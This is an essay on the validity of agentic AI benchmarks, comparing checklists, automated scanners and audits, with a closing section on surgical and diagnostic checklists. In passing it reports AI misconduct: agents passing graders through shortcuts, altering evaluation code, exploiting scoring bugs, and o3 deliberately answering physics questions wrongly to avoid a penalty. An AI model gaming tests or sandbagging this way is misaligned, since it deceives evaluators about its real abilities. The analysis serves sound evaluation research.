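The checklist scores don't reflect how serious this is, because every item counts equally. SWE-Lancer meets eight of the ten task-validity items. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, meets only six because it lost points for things like unstated tool versions and rate limits.

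The evidence for the checklist is also partly circular. Zhu and colleagues give the origin of each item, and several items come from faults in the benchmarks they went on to assess. The item about agents that list every possible answer comes from τ-bench and WebArena, and both benchmarks then failed it. SWE-Lancer was a source for the item on keeping agents away from the correct answers. The ten assessments therefore show that the items describe real faults, but are weak evidence that the checklist would find faults in a benchmark it wasn't based on.

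### The repair of CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, is a better test of the checklist because it wasn't among the 17. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to find and repair two faults in the benchmark.

One involved an attack in which the agent slips a command into a website's database query. The command makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

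The other attack required the agent to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, and the agent could do that directly from the same network. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this route.

These corrections are large, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. But the size of the corrections shows how much the faults mattered, not how much the checklist helped. Nobody had a similar team inspect CVE-Bench without the checklist. The checklist and CVE-Bench also have the same lead author, so the people doing the inspection knew the benchmark very well.

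They classified the SLEEP fault under an item requiring that "ground truth includes all states achievable after success". Read literally, this item covers graders that leave out valid outcomes, but this grader accepted too much, so a newcomer could easily have awarded the point. They discovered the server fault while running trial attacks for the item about an automatic solver, when they noticed that agents passed this attack every time. The item gave them a reason to run the trials, but they still had to recognize that the result was suspicious.

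### Would another assessor give the same scores?

Zhu and colleagues published one set of manual scores and no measure of agreement between assessors. They say they omitted error bars because rerunning their experiments produces identical numbers. That is reasonable for the experiments, but a second assessor might have scored the benchmarks differently.

Their own paper gives some reason to expect this:

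- In the main text, they fault WebArena for using a language-model grader without validating its accuracy. In the appendix, they award the point because WebArena's designers had measured the grader's accuracy.
- In the main text, their example of failing to clear old data is KernelBench, which left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory. In the appendix, KernelBench passes that item, although it fails the one on isolating the agent from the answers.
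- A do-nothing agent can pass 4.4% of WebArena, and WebArena loses the point for exploitable weaknesses. τ-bench keeps the same point, although such an agent passes 38% of its airline tasks.

Some of these may be mistakes in a long appendix. In the τ-bench case, the team did record the fault, but under items about the grader. So two assessors could agree that a benchmark is broken and still disagree on many individual items. A study of agreement would therefore need to compare the faults they found as well as their scores.

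### Who could check each item?

The list mixes items that a clerk could verify with items that need an expert. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the one-page version, gives the wording of all 43. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

| What the assessor has to do | All 43 items | The 30 validity items | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look something up | 21 | 8 | The designers state the tool versions; they report confidence intervals |
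| Run a test | 11 | 11 | The grader handles negation; repeated tests give the same result |
| Answer the expert's own question | 11 | 11 | The agent has no access to the correct answers; the test inputs cover every relevant variation |

Another reader would classify several items in the table differently. For example, an assessor who trusts the designers can simply look up whether each task "is verified to be solvable", but checking the tasks again takes an expert. Zhu and colleagues often relied on the designers' own papers for such items, so the table counts them as lookups.

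Most of the items a clerk could settle are about reporting. A clerk could settle only about a quarter of the 30 items on whether the score is valid. No item explicitly asks for professional judgment, but many require it because they use words such as "relevant", "sufficiently" and "trivial".

The item on exploitable weaknesses shows how a checklist can omit an expert's method. In their paper, Zhu and colleagues advise looking for agents that consistently fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones, much like METR's warning signs. The one-page version leaves out this advice, which a newcomer could use, and keeps only the conclusion the assessor is supposed to reach.

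Even a lookup item can hide a difficult question. One reporting item requires a numerical estimate of how much unavoidable flaws affect the results. As a model of good reporting, Zhu and colleagues corrected the leaderboard of BIRD, a benchmark where agents turn questions into database queries. A check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the answer keys were wrong. If *e* is this share and *s* is the recorded success rate, their corrected rate is

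*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*s*, which equals (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(1 − *s*).

The top entry falls from 74.9% to about 69%, and with the margin of error included, its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 13. This result is useful, but the formula's last term assumes that every failure recorded against a wrong answer key was really a correct answer, which makes little sense for weak models. T5-Base rises from 6.3% to about 16.5% because the formula credits it with correct answers on 94% of the tasks with wrong keys and only 6% of the others. A clerk would award the checklist point because a number was reported, but an expert would object to how it was calculated.

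### A grading rubric and government guidance

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a rubric for studies instead of a checklist for benchmarks. An assessor rates each study as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient. To earn the top rating for measuring what it claims to measure, a study must define the ability or behaviour precisely, distinguish it from similar ones, and address other explanations for the results, such as memorization.

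The requirement to address other explanations is much broader than any of the checklist's validity items. It could cover refusals, a missing software package or a fault that nobody has seen before, but only if the assessor thinks of it. General criteria like this miss fewer problems in principle but give newcomers less help.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the US government's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. CAISI, which is part of NIST, took another approach and organized the draft's voluntary practices by stage of work: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Many faults arise only when someone runs a benchmark with a particular model and scaffold, so guidance organized this way can address problems that a checklist for benchmark design can't easily cover. NIST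 notes that automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organizations would also have the most trouble with any practice that depends on expert judgment.

NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies, has a narrower scope. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not address whether a particular score is spurious. For problems specific to testing agents, it refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft and METR's protocol.

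### Faults that came to light later

Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench were the only three benchmarks to meet all ten task-validity items. Researchers have since documented faults in all three, which makes it possible to see how the checklist had dealt with them:

| Fault documented in late 2025 or 2026 | Closest item | Score from Zhu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified: models remember solutions from training | Measures to prevent contamination | Fail |
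| SWE-bench Verified: agents find the fix in newer code | Agent isolated from correct answers | Pass |
| SWE-bench Verified: tests reject correct fixes | Tests checked for correctness and quality | Pass |
| τ-bench: answer keys conflict with the airline's policy | Correct answers verified | Pass |
| τ-bench: customers' instructions are ambiguous | Each task verified as solvable | Pass |
| Cybench: agents find answers online | Agent isolated from correct answers | Pass |
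| Cybench: agents refuse to continue | None | – |

The contamination item correctly flagged SWE-bench Verified, but seven of the ten benchmarks failed that item, so the warning was not very specific.

Several of the passes were correct under the literal wording of the items. τ-bench's designers had verified its answer keys by hand, and software engineers had reviewed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The items record only that someone checked, and in both cases the reviewers had missed problems.

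Zhu and colleagues mistakenly passed SWE-bench Verified on the checklist item for isolating the agent. They reasoned that the agent couldn't access the host computer's files, but the fix was in the version history of the project the agent was working on. The checklist had the right item, but the assessors didn't think of this route to the fix.

Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain this, since several of the checklist's authors, including Sayash Kapoor and Cozmin Ududec, also worked on the later τ-bench audit by Kirgis and colleagues. The method seems to have mattered more than the people involved. The reasons given for the checklist's scores on τ-bench refer mostly to the benchmark's paper and setup, whereas the audit began with agents' results and transcripts.

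The list omits refusals and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, perhaps because both depend on the model and the prompt as well as the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing well on physics questions, so it should answer incorrectly. An assessor could inspect every part of the benchmark, find nothing wrong with it, and still miss this problem.

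### Can the list keep up?

Kirgis and colleagues argue, partly from experience, that nobody can foresee every shortcut. Agents have already altered evaluation code and exploited scoring bugs in ways designers hadn't expected, and more capable agents will probably find more creative shortcuts. If so, a checklist that is complete today would become incomplete as models improve. The researchers conclude that evaluators need to examine transcripts however good the benchmark is.

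Checklists can be updated to cover what they miss. Zhu and colleagues based theirs partly on earlier faults, accept that it may not be exhaustive, and set up a website for updates. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi have since asked for refusals to be counted separately, which would fill one gap. NIST invited readers to name practices missing from its draft, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings from research on agent reliability.

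Adding known faults to a checklist works well when those faults recur, and many do. Agents have found leaked answers on several benchmarks, so a warning based on one benchmark helps evaluators check the next. But a new fault may lead to misleading scores until someone adds it to the list.

Whoever adds an item must also choose how specific to make it. After the discovery on SWE-bench Verified, one could add "delete later versions from the project's history". A clerk could verify that, but an agent with internet access could still download a newer release of the same software. The general item about isolating the agent covers both routes to the fix, but SWE-bench Verified passed it while the fix was still in the history.

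Some newer lists include parts of the expert's method as well as known faults. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, requires evaluators to record, before a run, the performance they expect and how that expectation will limit their interpretation of the results. This makes a surprising score harder to explain away. Stating an expected result is also the first step in finding a fault that isn't on the list, though an evaluator could meet the requirement with almost any number.

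## Can automated scanners replace the expert reader?

The simplest scanners search transcripts for fixed words. Most newer ones give a language model the transcript and a written description of a fault, and ask whether the fault is present. The accuracy of such a scanner is only a rough test of how much of an expert's judgment the description captures, because a model can misread a good description or compensate for a poor one with what it learned in training.

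### Building a scanner for refusals

Dubois and colleagues describe in detail how they built a refusal scanner for Cybench. Their search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" had missed too many cases, so they wrote a rubric with four categories and had a language model assign one to each transcript:

- **No refusal:** the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- **Partial refusal:** the agent refuses at some point but makes meaningful progress in the end.
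- **Indirect refusal:** the agent avoids the task without openly declining it.
- **Critical refusal:** the agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The grading model read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse early and comply later. In a trial on the first few transcripts, the grading model sometimes kept working on the hacking puzzle instead of grading the attempt, so the team made the prompt more explicit.

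To check the scanner, they compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A hit is a real fault that the scanner flags. Leaving a sound case unflagged doesn't count as a hit, so a scanner can't score well on a rare fault by flagging nothing.

On 400 samples, the scanner's F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998, and it chose the right category 99.0% of the time. If the team calculated F1 for refusals in the usual way, the scanner made exactly one mistake in detecting them, and at least half the samples contained a refusal, which is a higher rate than most benchmark faults have.

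The result has some weaknesses. One researcher made all the labels, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective, so it's unknown whether a second person would have agreed. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner model but credits the score to Claude Sonnet 4. This matters because Dubois and colleagues themselves advise revalidating a scanner whenever the model changes.

The 0.998 also dates from before the team widened its definition to include agents that abandon a puzzle as unsolvable. So it seems that the model applied the rubric almost exactly as its author did while the rubric still had a gap, which a person found by reading.

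### Four kinds of fault

Mohl and colleagues tried the same approach on faults in the benchmarks themselves. They reviewed the 30 validity items in the checklist by Zhu and colleagues and judged 11 well suited to transcript scanning. Another 11 seemed easier to check in other ways, and they ruled out the remaining eight, including one on whether the designers state the tool versions. They used the suitable items to build scanners for leaked or remembered answers, tool failures, guessable answers and unclear answer formats.

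Five people graded transcripts on the severity scale of 0 to 3, and two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same with identical prompts. The team wrote and adjusted the prompts on one set of transcripts, froze them, and then tested them on another. The test set had new tasks from CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and three benchmarks not used in development (KernelBench, τ²-bench and CVE-Bench).

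In the results below, a grade of 2 or 3 counts as a fault. The reviewers deliberately graded a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, and the team reweighted the results to correct for this.

| Fault | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessable answer | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 0.54 |
| Leaked or remembered answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 0.50 |
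| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 0.30 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 0.27 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 0.14 |

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it left alone.

Whether an answer is guessable is mostly clear from the task itself. If a question asks for the colour of a line on a chart, any reader can see few plausible answers. Tool failures are harder to judge because agents often run into errors, and whether an error is a fault depends on what the benchmark's designer intended. The GPT-5.4 scanner often flagged CORE-Bench runs in which the agent struggled to install software, although installing it is part of that test.

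A reviewer could reasonably call the installation trouble in CORE-Bench a flaw, even though the designers intended it. Mohl and colleagues report that it was by far the most common reason for failure on the medium-difficulty tasks, which makes those tasks less useful for measuring whether an agent can reproduce research.

The gap between F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.27 also exaggerates how much worse GPT-5.4 was at detecting tool failures than guessable answers. Its specificity was slightly higher for tool failures, but the published rates imply that they occurred in only about 3–6% of transcripts, compared with about 20% for guessable answers. When a fault is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. Among the transcripts that people checked, GPT-5.4 had nine hits and 46 false alarms for tool failures. If tool failures had been as common as guessable answers,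 the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an F1 score of about 0.68.

Sonnet 4.6 flagged only two of the ten tool failures that the reviewers confirmed, and the rarity of such failures doesn't explain why it missed the rest. With so few confirmed cases, though, all the figures for tool failures are very uncertain. Yet Sonnet 4.6, unlike GPT-5.4, correctly treated installation in CORE-Bench as part of the test. Both models had the same prompt, so a model can sometimes infer the designer's intention without being told, but this didn't make Sonnet 4.6 a good detector.

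GPT-5.4 misinterpreted the format of τ²-bench. In one transcript, the simulated customer asks which order contains a tablet, and the customer-service agent gives the order number. GPT-5.4 treated this as a leaked answer and scored it 3, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer scored it 0. The development set contained no conversations with a customer, so nobody had thought to explain them in the prompt.

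A more basic limit is that transcripts may not reveal a serious fault in the benchmark. During development, the team planted leaks by giving agents the correct solution in a hidden instruction. The agents often ignored it and did the task honestly, sometimes failing, so the transcripts rarely showed the leak clearly.

### How good is the human standard?

All of these scores treat the human grades as correct. Mohl and colleagues warn against taking the grades as definitive, since their reviewers often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a violation. They settled ambiguous cases by discussion to reach a single grade for each transcript, but another five people might have settled on different grades.

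On the test set, the reviewers could also see the scanners' output before grading. Dubois and colleagues recommend against this because a reviewer who reads a confident explanation may accept it. The reviewers graded the development set without the scanners' output, which allows a partial check. For leaked answers, the F1 scores there were 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for Sonnet 4.6, almost the same as the 0.50 that both models got on the test set. This is mildly reassuring, but the team had adjusted the prompts on the development set. That should have raised the scores there, and it could have hidden a similar rise in the test scores caused by reviewers seeing the output.

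The human grades may also be too lenient. The scanners found faults that Mohl and colleagues say would have been difficult or impossible for their reviewers to find without help. They believe nobody had reported how easily agents could guess or look up answers on CORE-Bench. If people overlooked other faults too, some of the "false alarms" may have been correct.

### Auditing the benchmark's own files

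A transcript scanner can't find a fault in a grader whose code it isn't given. Two other systems use language models to read the benchmark's files as well as the transcripts.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and asks it to look for contradictions among them. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one, the instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another. In another, the agent has to list drugs by their chemical notation, but the grader looks for their ordinary names. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark before its release. But the 12 include only defects that BenchGuard found, so they can't show how many it missed.

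A better test of this used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them (54%). Five models together identified 20 (83%), for less than $15. They also made 272 reports that matched none of the experts' corrections, and a person needed almost an hour to sort through them. Most were minor or debatable, but Tu and colleagues found five groups that were strong candidates for inconsistencies.

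In one task, the reference solution drops two samples, which the instructions don't mention. All five models noticed this, but the expert review missed it. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution had a good scientific reason to remove the samples and so didn't notice that the instructions left out the step. In this case, knowing the subject well may have made the fault harder to see.

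Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, worked on a much larger scale. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, lets a model explore a benchmark's files with a command line. Using Claude Opus 4.7, it examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. When people checked a sample of 56 major issues, they judged 73% fully correct and another 18% partly correct. The 25.7% therefore includes some false alarms. It also excludes any issues the system missed.

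Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 give some idea of how much an automated scanner might find. Auto Benchmark Audit, running on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to transcripts, found 14 of the 21 substantive problems that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed without seeing the audit, and partly identified three more.

When the system audited the same benchmarks with and without transcripts, the audit of the files alone rated as major only about half of the issues that the audit with transcripts rated as major. Similarly, in the τ-bench audits, reading the agents' attempts exposed faults that an assessment of the benchmark's design had missed.

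Models also detect some contradictions better than others. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking (2026)* examined benchmarks that pair a math problem written in words with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Models found explicit mismatches between the two far more reliably than cases where the Lean version failed to preserve the intended meaning. They caught most errors, but raised so many false alarms that people had to filter the results.

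### Do stronger models close the gap?

The most recent comparison is in *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for generating professional tasks. Two people with finance backgrounds reviewed the system's finance tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra then reviewed 50 of those tasks with all the same materials, including the reference answer, the scoring rules and the original documents.

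Both models found all five problems that the experts had found, a better result than in the earlier studies. But five is a small number, and a model that misses a third of all problems would still find all five about 13% of the time.

False alarms were still common. Fable 5.2 raised nine and Astra raised seven. In most of them, the model treated a normal requirement about wording, precision or format as unfair. Sometimes the models overlooked a limit already set in the question. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can serve as a first screen, with an expert checking what they flag.

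The experts weren't very consistent either. Across 186 finance tasks, one reviewer flagged 14 and the other flagged five, with only four in common. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.40, while the models' agreement with the experts' final verdicts on the smaller set was 0.44 and 0.52. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the models don't fall far short of a single human reviewer.

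But stronger models don't always agree. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures (2026)* had several models mark the step at which an agent's attempt went wrong. The two most similar distinct models, GPT-5.5 and o3, chose the same step in only 21 of 57 transcripts. Two GPT-6 judges agreed in 52 of 57, but they reported a mistake in eight of ten successful attempts. An agent can make a mistake and recover, so some of those reports could be right. Still, agreement between two closely related models is weak evidence that either has found the real cause.

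How a model checks answers may matter as much as how capable it is. VADE normally has a second model work out each answer from the evidence without seeing the reference answer, then compares the two. Chen and colleagues tested a different method on 133 defects that VADE had exposed, asking GPT-5.6 Sol to find them by reading the reference answer alongside the evidence. It missed 32% entirely. Many of these reference answers were consistent and well supported, but the evidence also supported a different answer that the scoring rules would have rejected. Someone who only checks a given answer has little reason to think of another.

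(This experiment included only defects that the independent attempt had found. Reading might have found others that it missed.)

To deal with false alarms, *Veritas (2026)* counts a model's complaint about a grader only if the model can produce an answer that makes the real grader behave as predicted. On τ²-bench, this confirmed weaknesses in the graders of 57 out of 146 tasks. For 33 of these, the grader correctly failed an agent that did nothing, but it passed one whose result was almost right. A check with an empty solution can't catch these weaknesses. Running the grader only shows which verdict it gives, so a person or model still has to judge that the almost-right result should fail.

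### Can someone write the missing context down?

On an optimistic reading, the scanners did poorly on tool failures because they lacked a few facts that somebody could have supplied. A sentence saying that CORE-Bench agents must install their own software would probably have removed many of GPT-5.4's false alarms, and another could have explained the customer in τ²-bench.

CAISI's search for cheating worked this way. According to Hamin and Edelman, the reviewing models received a benchmark-specific rubric, examples of what to include and exclude, and information about the intended solution. Such scanners are becoming routine, and an example configuration in METR's *Running Scout Scans* includes one for broken environments.

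A small experiment shows that the right instructions and evidence can greatly improve fault detection without a stronger model. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the transcripts of a simulated support desk. A fairly small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of four types of fault. These faults didn't change the reply, so the model couldn't tell faulty runs from sound ones and flagged both equally often. When shown the steps and told to check each one, the same model flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 sound runs. The support desk was much simpler than a real benchmark, though, and the faults were of known types.

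The other reading is that each new benchmark needs fresh judgment about which facts to supply. CAISI's rubrics were specific to each benchmark. The team refined them by starting with "overzealous" reviewers and checking the flags by hand, so someone had to recognize which flags were mistaken before the rubric could exclude them.

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest? (2026)* tests the value of a list more directly, in finance. A backtest tries out a trading strategy on past data, and the study planted 48 flaws of eight types in descriptions of backtests. The main model found all 48 when the prompt named the types. Without the names, it found 39 in the descriptions and 35 when the same kinds of flaws appeared in code. Naming the types helped most with one flaw, preparing the data with information from the whole period, which lets the strategy use information from later dates. The model found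 all six cases in each format when the prompt named this flaw. Otherwise, it found none in the descriptions and one in the code.

The model could evidently recognize that flaw, but it didn't look for it unprompted. It also found about three-quarters of the flaws without any list, so the list accounts for only part of its success. These were known types, however, and the study can't show how well a model would detect a flaw that no expert has yet described.

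I think the evidence supports the optimistic reading for faults that people already understand. It is weaker for new benchmarks, where it is often hard to discover which assumption needs stating. Wang and colleagues argue that the experts who write tasks are the least likely to state their assumptions, because they take them for granted. Asking those experts for more documentation may therefore still leave the assumptions unstated.

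A direct test would be to rerun the tool-failure scanners on the same transcripts after adding a short statement of each designer's intentions. Mohl and colleagues didn't vary the amount of context this way. The result would show how much designers can explain in advance only if they wrote the statements before seeing any flags, since statements written afterwards would also include what they had learned from the scanner's mistakes.

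## What do checklists achieve in medicine, in surgery and in diagnosis?

No published trial appears to have compared AI evaluators who use a checklist with evaluators who don't, but doctors have studied medical checklists in hundreds of thousands of patients. In surgery, a checklist mostly reminds a trained team of steps it already knows. Diagnosis is closer to recognizing a spurious result, because the doctor doesn't know at the start what is wrong.

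### What the surgical checklist asks

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating rooms. The team stops three times to go through it. A hospital audit, *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance*, explains what each pause is for:

| Pause | When | What the team confirms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in | Before anaesthesia | The patient's identity and readiness for anaesthesia |
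| Time-out | Before the first cut | The planned procedure and its critical steps |
| Sign-out | Before the patient leaves the room | The counts (of swabs, for example) and the plan for recovery |

Some items concern specific safeguards, such as whether the patient received antibiotics in time to prevent an infection. The list mainly serves to confirm things, since somebody in the room already knows the answer to most items or can quickly find out. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a July 2026 review of heart surgery, points out that the pauses also get the team to discuss the particular patient's risks. This discussion takes judgment, unlike confirming most of the items.

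### Eight hospitals, then 101

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports deaths and complications among 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service started a national programme within weeks.

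Ontario encouraged hospitals to adopt surgical checklists by making them report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, treated this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period that ended three months before the hospital introduced the checklist with one that began three months after.

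Both studies compare before with after, so they can't separate the checklist's effect from the effect of anything else that changed in between. A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem with a stepped-wedge design, in which every group starts without the checklist and the groups switch to it one after another in random order. During the switchover, some groups have the checklist and others don't, so the researchers can allow for a general improvement in care. The Norwegian figures below come from a review of 25 studies by de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

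| Study | Operations | Deaths, without and with the list | Complications, without and with the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 7,688 | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71%, 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86%, 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, two Norwegian hospitals | 5,295 | 1.6%, 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9%, 11.5% |

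The well-known result in the first row is based on only roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. The effect also varied a lot between hospitals. According to de Jager and colleagues, complications fell significantly in only three of the eight, in Jordan, the Philippines and England. In the Philippines they fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. If every hospital had contributed the same number of patients, the Philippine hospital would account for about half of the overall drop.

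The checklist could still have some benefit despite the Ontario result. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data fit anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, but not a fall of almost half.

Some defenders of the checklist read too much into the same numbers. Bryce Taylor and three colleagues do so in *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, a reply published by Longwoods. They note that the death rate in Ontario fell by 0.06 percentage points, with a *P* value of 0.07, and conclude with "a 93% confidence level" that 70 people died because surgeons weren't using the checklist. But a *P* value of 0.07 means that if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7% of the time. It doesn't mean the fall was 93% likely to be real, and even a real fall could have had another cause.

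### Did Ontario's surgeons really use it?

Taylor and colleagues, two of whom had led Toronto's part of the original study, raised several objections to the Ontario findings. Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande repeated some of them in a 2019 debate with Urbach and Justin Dimick, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*

Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before the checklist was introduced with the three months after, and got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods. One complaint is that they measured the effect too soon, but this is hard to reconcile with the original study, which also compared three-month periods.

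Most of the operations were also low-risk, such as eye surgery, which could have hidden a benefit for sicker patients. But deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients admitted to hospital, and from 4.51% to 4.12% in emergency operations. These relative falls of 8% and 9% were about the same as for all operations together, and neither was significant.

The complaint about compliance is harder to dismiss. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody audited those reports. Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, writes with his colleagues that some surgeons there needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

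The Dutch patients whose teams completed the checklist had less than half the odds of dying. Urbach and Dimick caution against concluding from this that proper use saves lives, because teams that finish the list differ from teams that don't. A team might skip items when a patient is close to death, for instance, and the incomplete checklist would then be a sign of danger rather than its cause.

They make a similar criticism of the Norwegian trial, which left out patients in the checklist group whose teams hadn't complied. The staff also knew which patients had the checklist. Urbach and Dimick describe the Norwegian trial as the only published randomized study, but de Jager and colleagues include a second, on 700 patients in India, in which 10% died without the checklist and 5.7% with it.

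Scotland introduced the checklist with more support than Ontario did, as part of a national safety programme. Haynes and Gawande report that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during the programme, with no such change among patients who had no operation. That comparison makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but it can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Earlier Scottish figures were less dramatic. Taylor and colleagues cite an average fall of 0.06% a year, apparently in percentage points, as a success. Ontario's death rate fell by the same amount in about nine months.

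South Carolina ran a voluntary checklist programme with coaching and team training. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed it, but not in the state's other hospitals. Across the whole state, however, the programme had no measurable effect on deaths. The hospitals that completed it had chosen to join and stayed to the end, so they may have been the most ready to improve. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this, but answer that even motivated teams need a tool.

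### How the reviews count

De Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of surgical checklists. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one. None of the significant falls in deaths came from a developed country, perhaps because hospitals there already took most of the steps on the checklist. Only four of the 25 studies had a concurrent control group.

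A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), sounds much more favourable. It reports that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, but it counts any fall, significant or not. The 12 apparently include the Ontario study and one from Auckland, where deaths within 90 days went from 4% to 3% (*P* = 0.40) and outcomes had begun improving before the checklist was introduced. The 2026 review of heart surgery also associates checklists with fewer deaths and complications, but it is a narrative review and doesn't pool the results.

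On this evidence, the checklist probably reduces complications when a team takes it seriously, but its effect on deaths in well-equipped hospitals is still uncertain. Ontario's experience suggests that requiring hospitals to complete a form isn't enough to produce the large gains of the original study.

### Remembered steps or better teamwork

The checklist may work by reminding people of particular steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The other main explanation is that it gets surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists to talk to each other, which could prevent mistakes the checklist doesn't cover.

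These explanations predict different patterns. If reminders do the work, the complications that the items target should fall and others shouldn't. If teamwork does, nearly everything should improve. The studies point both ways:

| Complication | Eight hospitals, before and after | Norway, without and with the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infection at the site of the operation | 6.2%, 3.4% | 2.2%, 1.5% (not significant) |
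| Pneumonia | 1.1%, 1.3% (not significant) | 3.7%, 1.9% |

In the eight hospitals, wound infections fell but pneumonia didn't, as one would expect if the checklist worked by reminding staff about antibiotics. In Norway, pneumonia, bleeding and heart complications all fell, which is consistent with better teamwork. The broad fall in Norway could also come from a bias in the trial that affected every outcome.

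Haynes and Gawande favour the explanation that checklists reduce deaths by improving teamwork. They say that the WHO designed the checklist to strengthen communication, and that in South Carolina, deaths fell most where staff reported the largest improvements in teamwork. Urbach and Dimick agree that checklists improve teamwork and want hospitals to keep using them, but they doubt that better teamwork saves many lives. They also find it implausible that checklists reduce deaths by reminding staff to do each step, because modern hospitals already required most of the steps and nobody has shown that any one of them reduces deaths by itself.

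A small American study in Qaiser and colleagues' review tried to separate the effect of team training from that of the checklist. Adverse events occurred in 23.6% of earlier operations, in 15.9% after team training alone, and in 8.2% when trained teams also used a checklist. But only 73 operations used the checklist, with about six adverse events, so the drop from 15.9% to 8.2% could be due to chance. Training doesn't reliably help either. In one British study, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% after a teamwork course and coaching, but fell slightly in a comparison group.

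### When the list omits the diagnosis

A diagnostic checklist may name possible diseases, name features to examine, or give general advice such as "consider alternatives". Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when a list of diseases leaves out the correct diagnosis.

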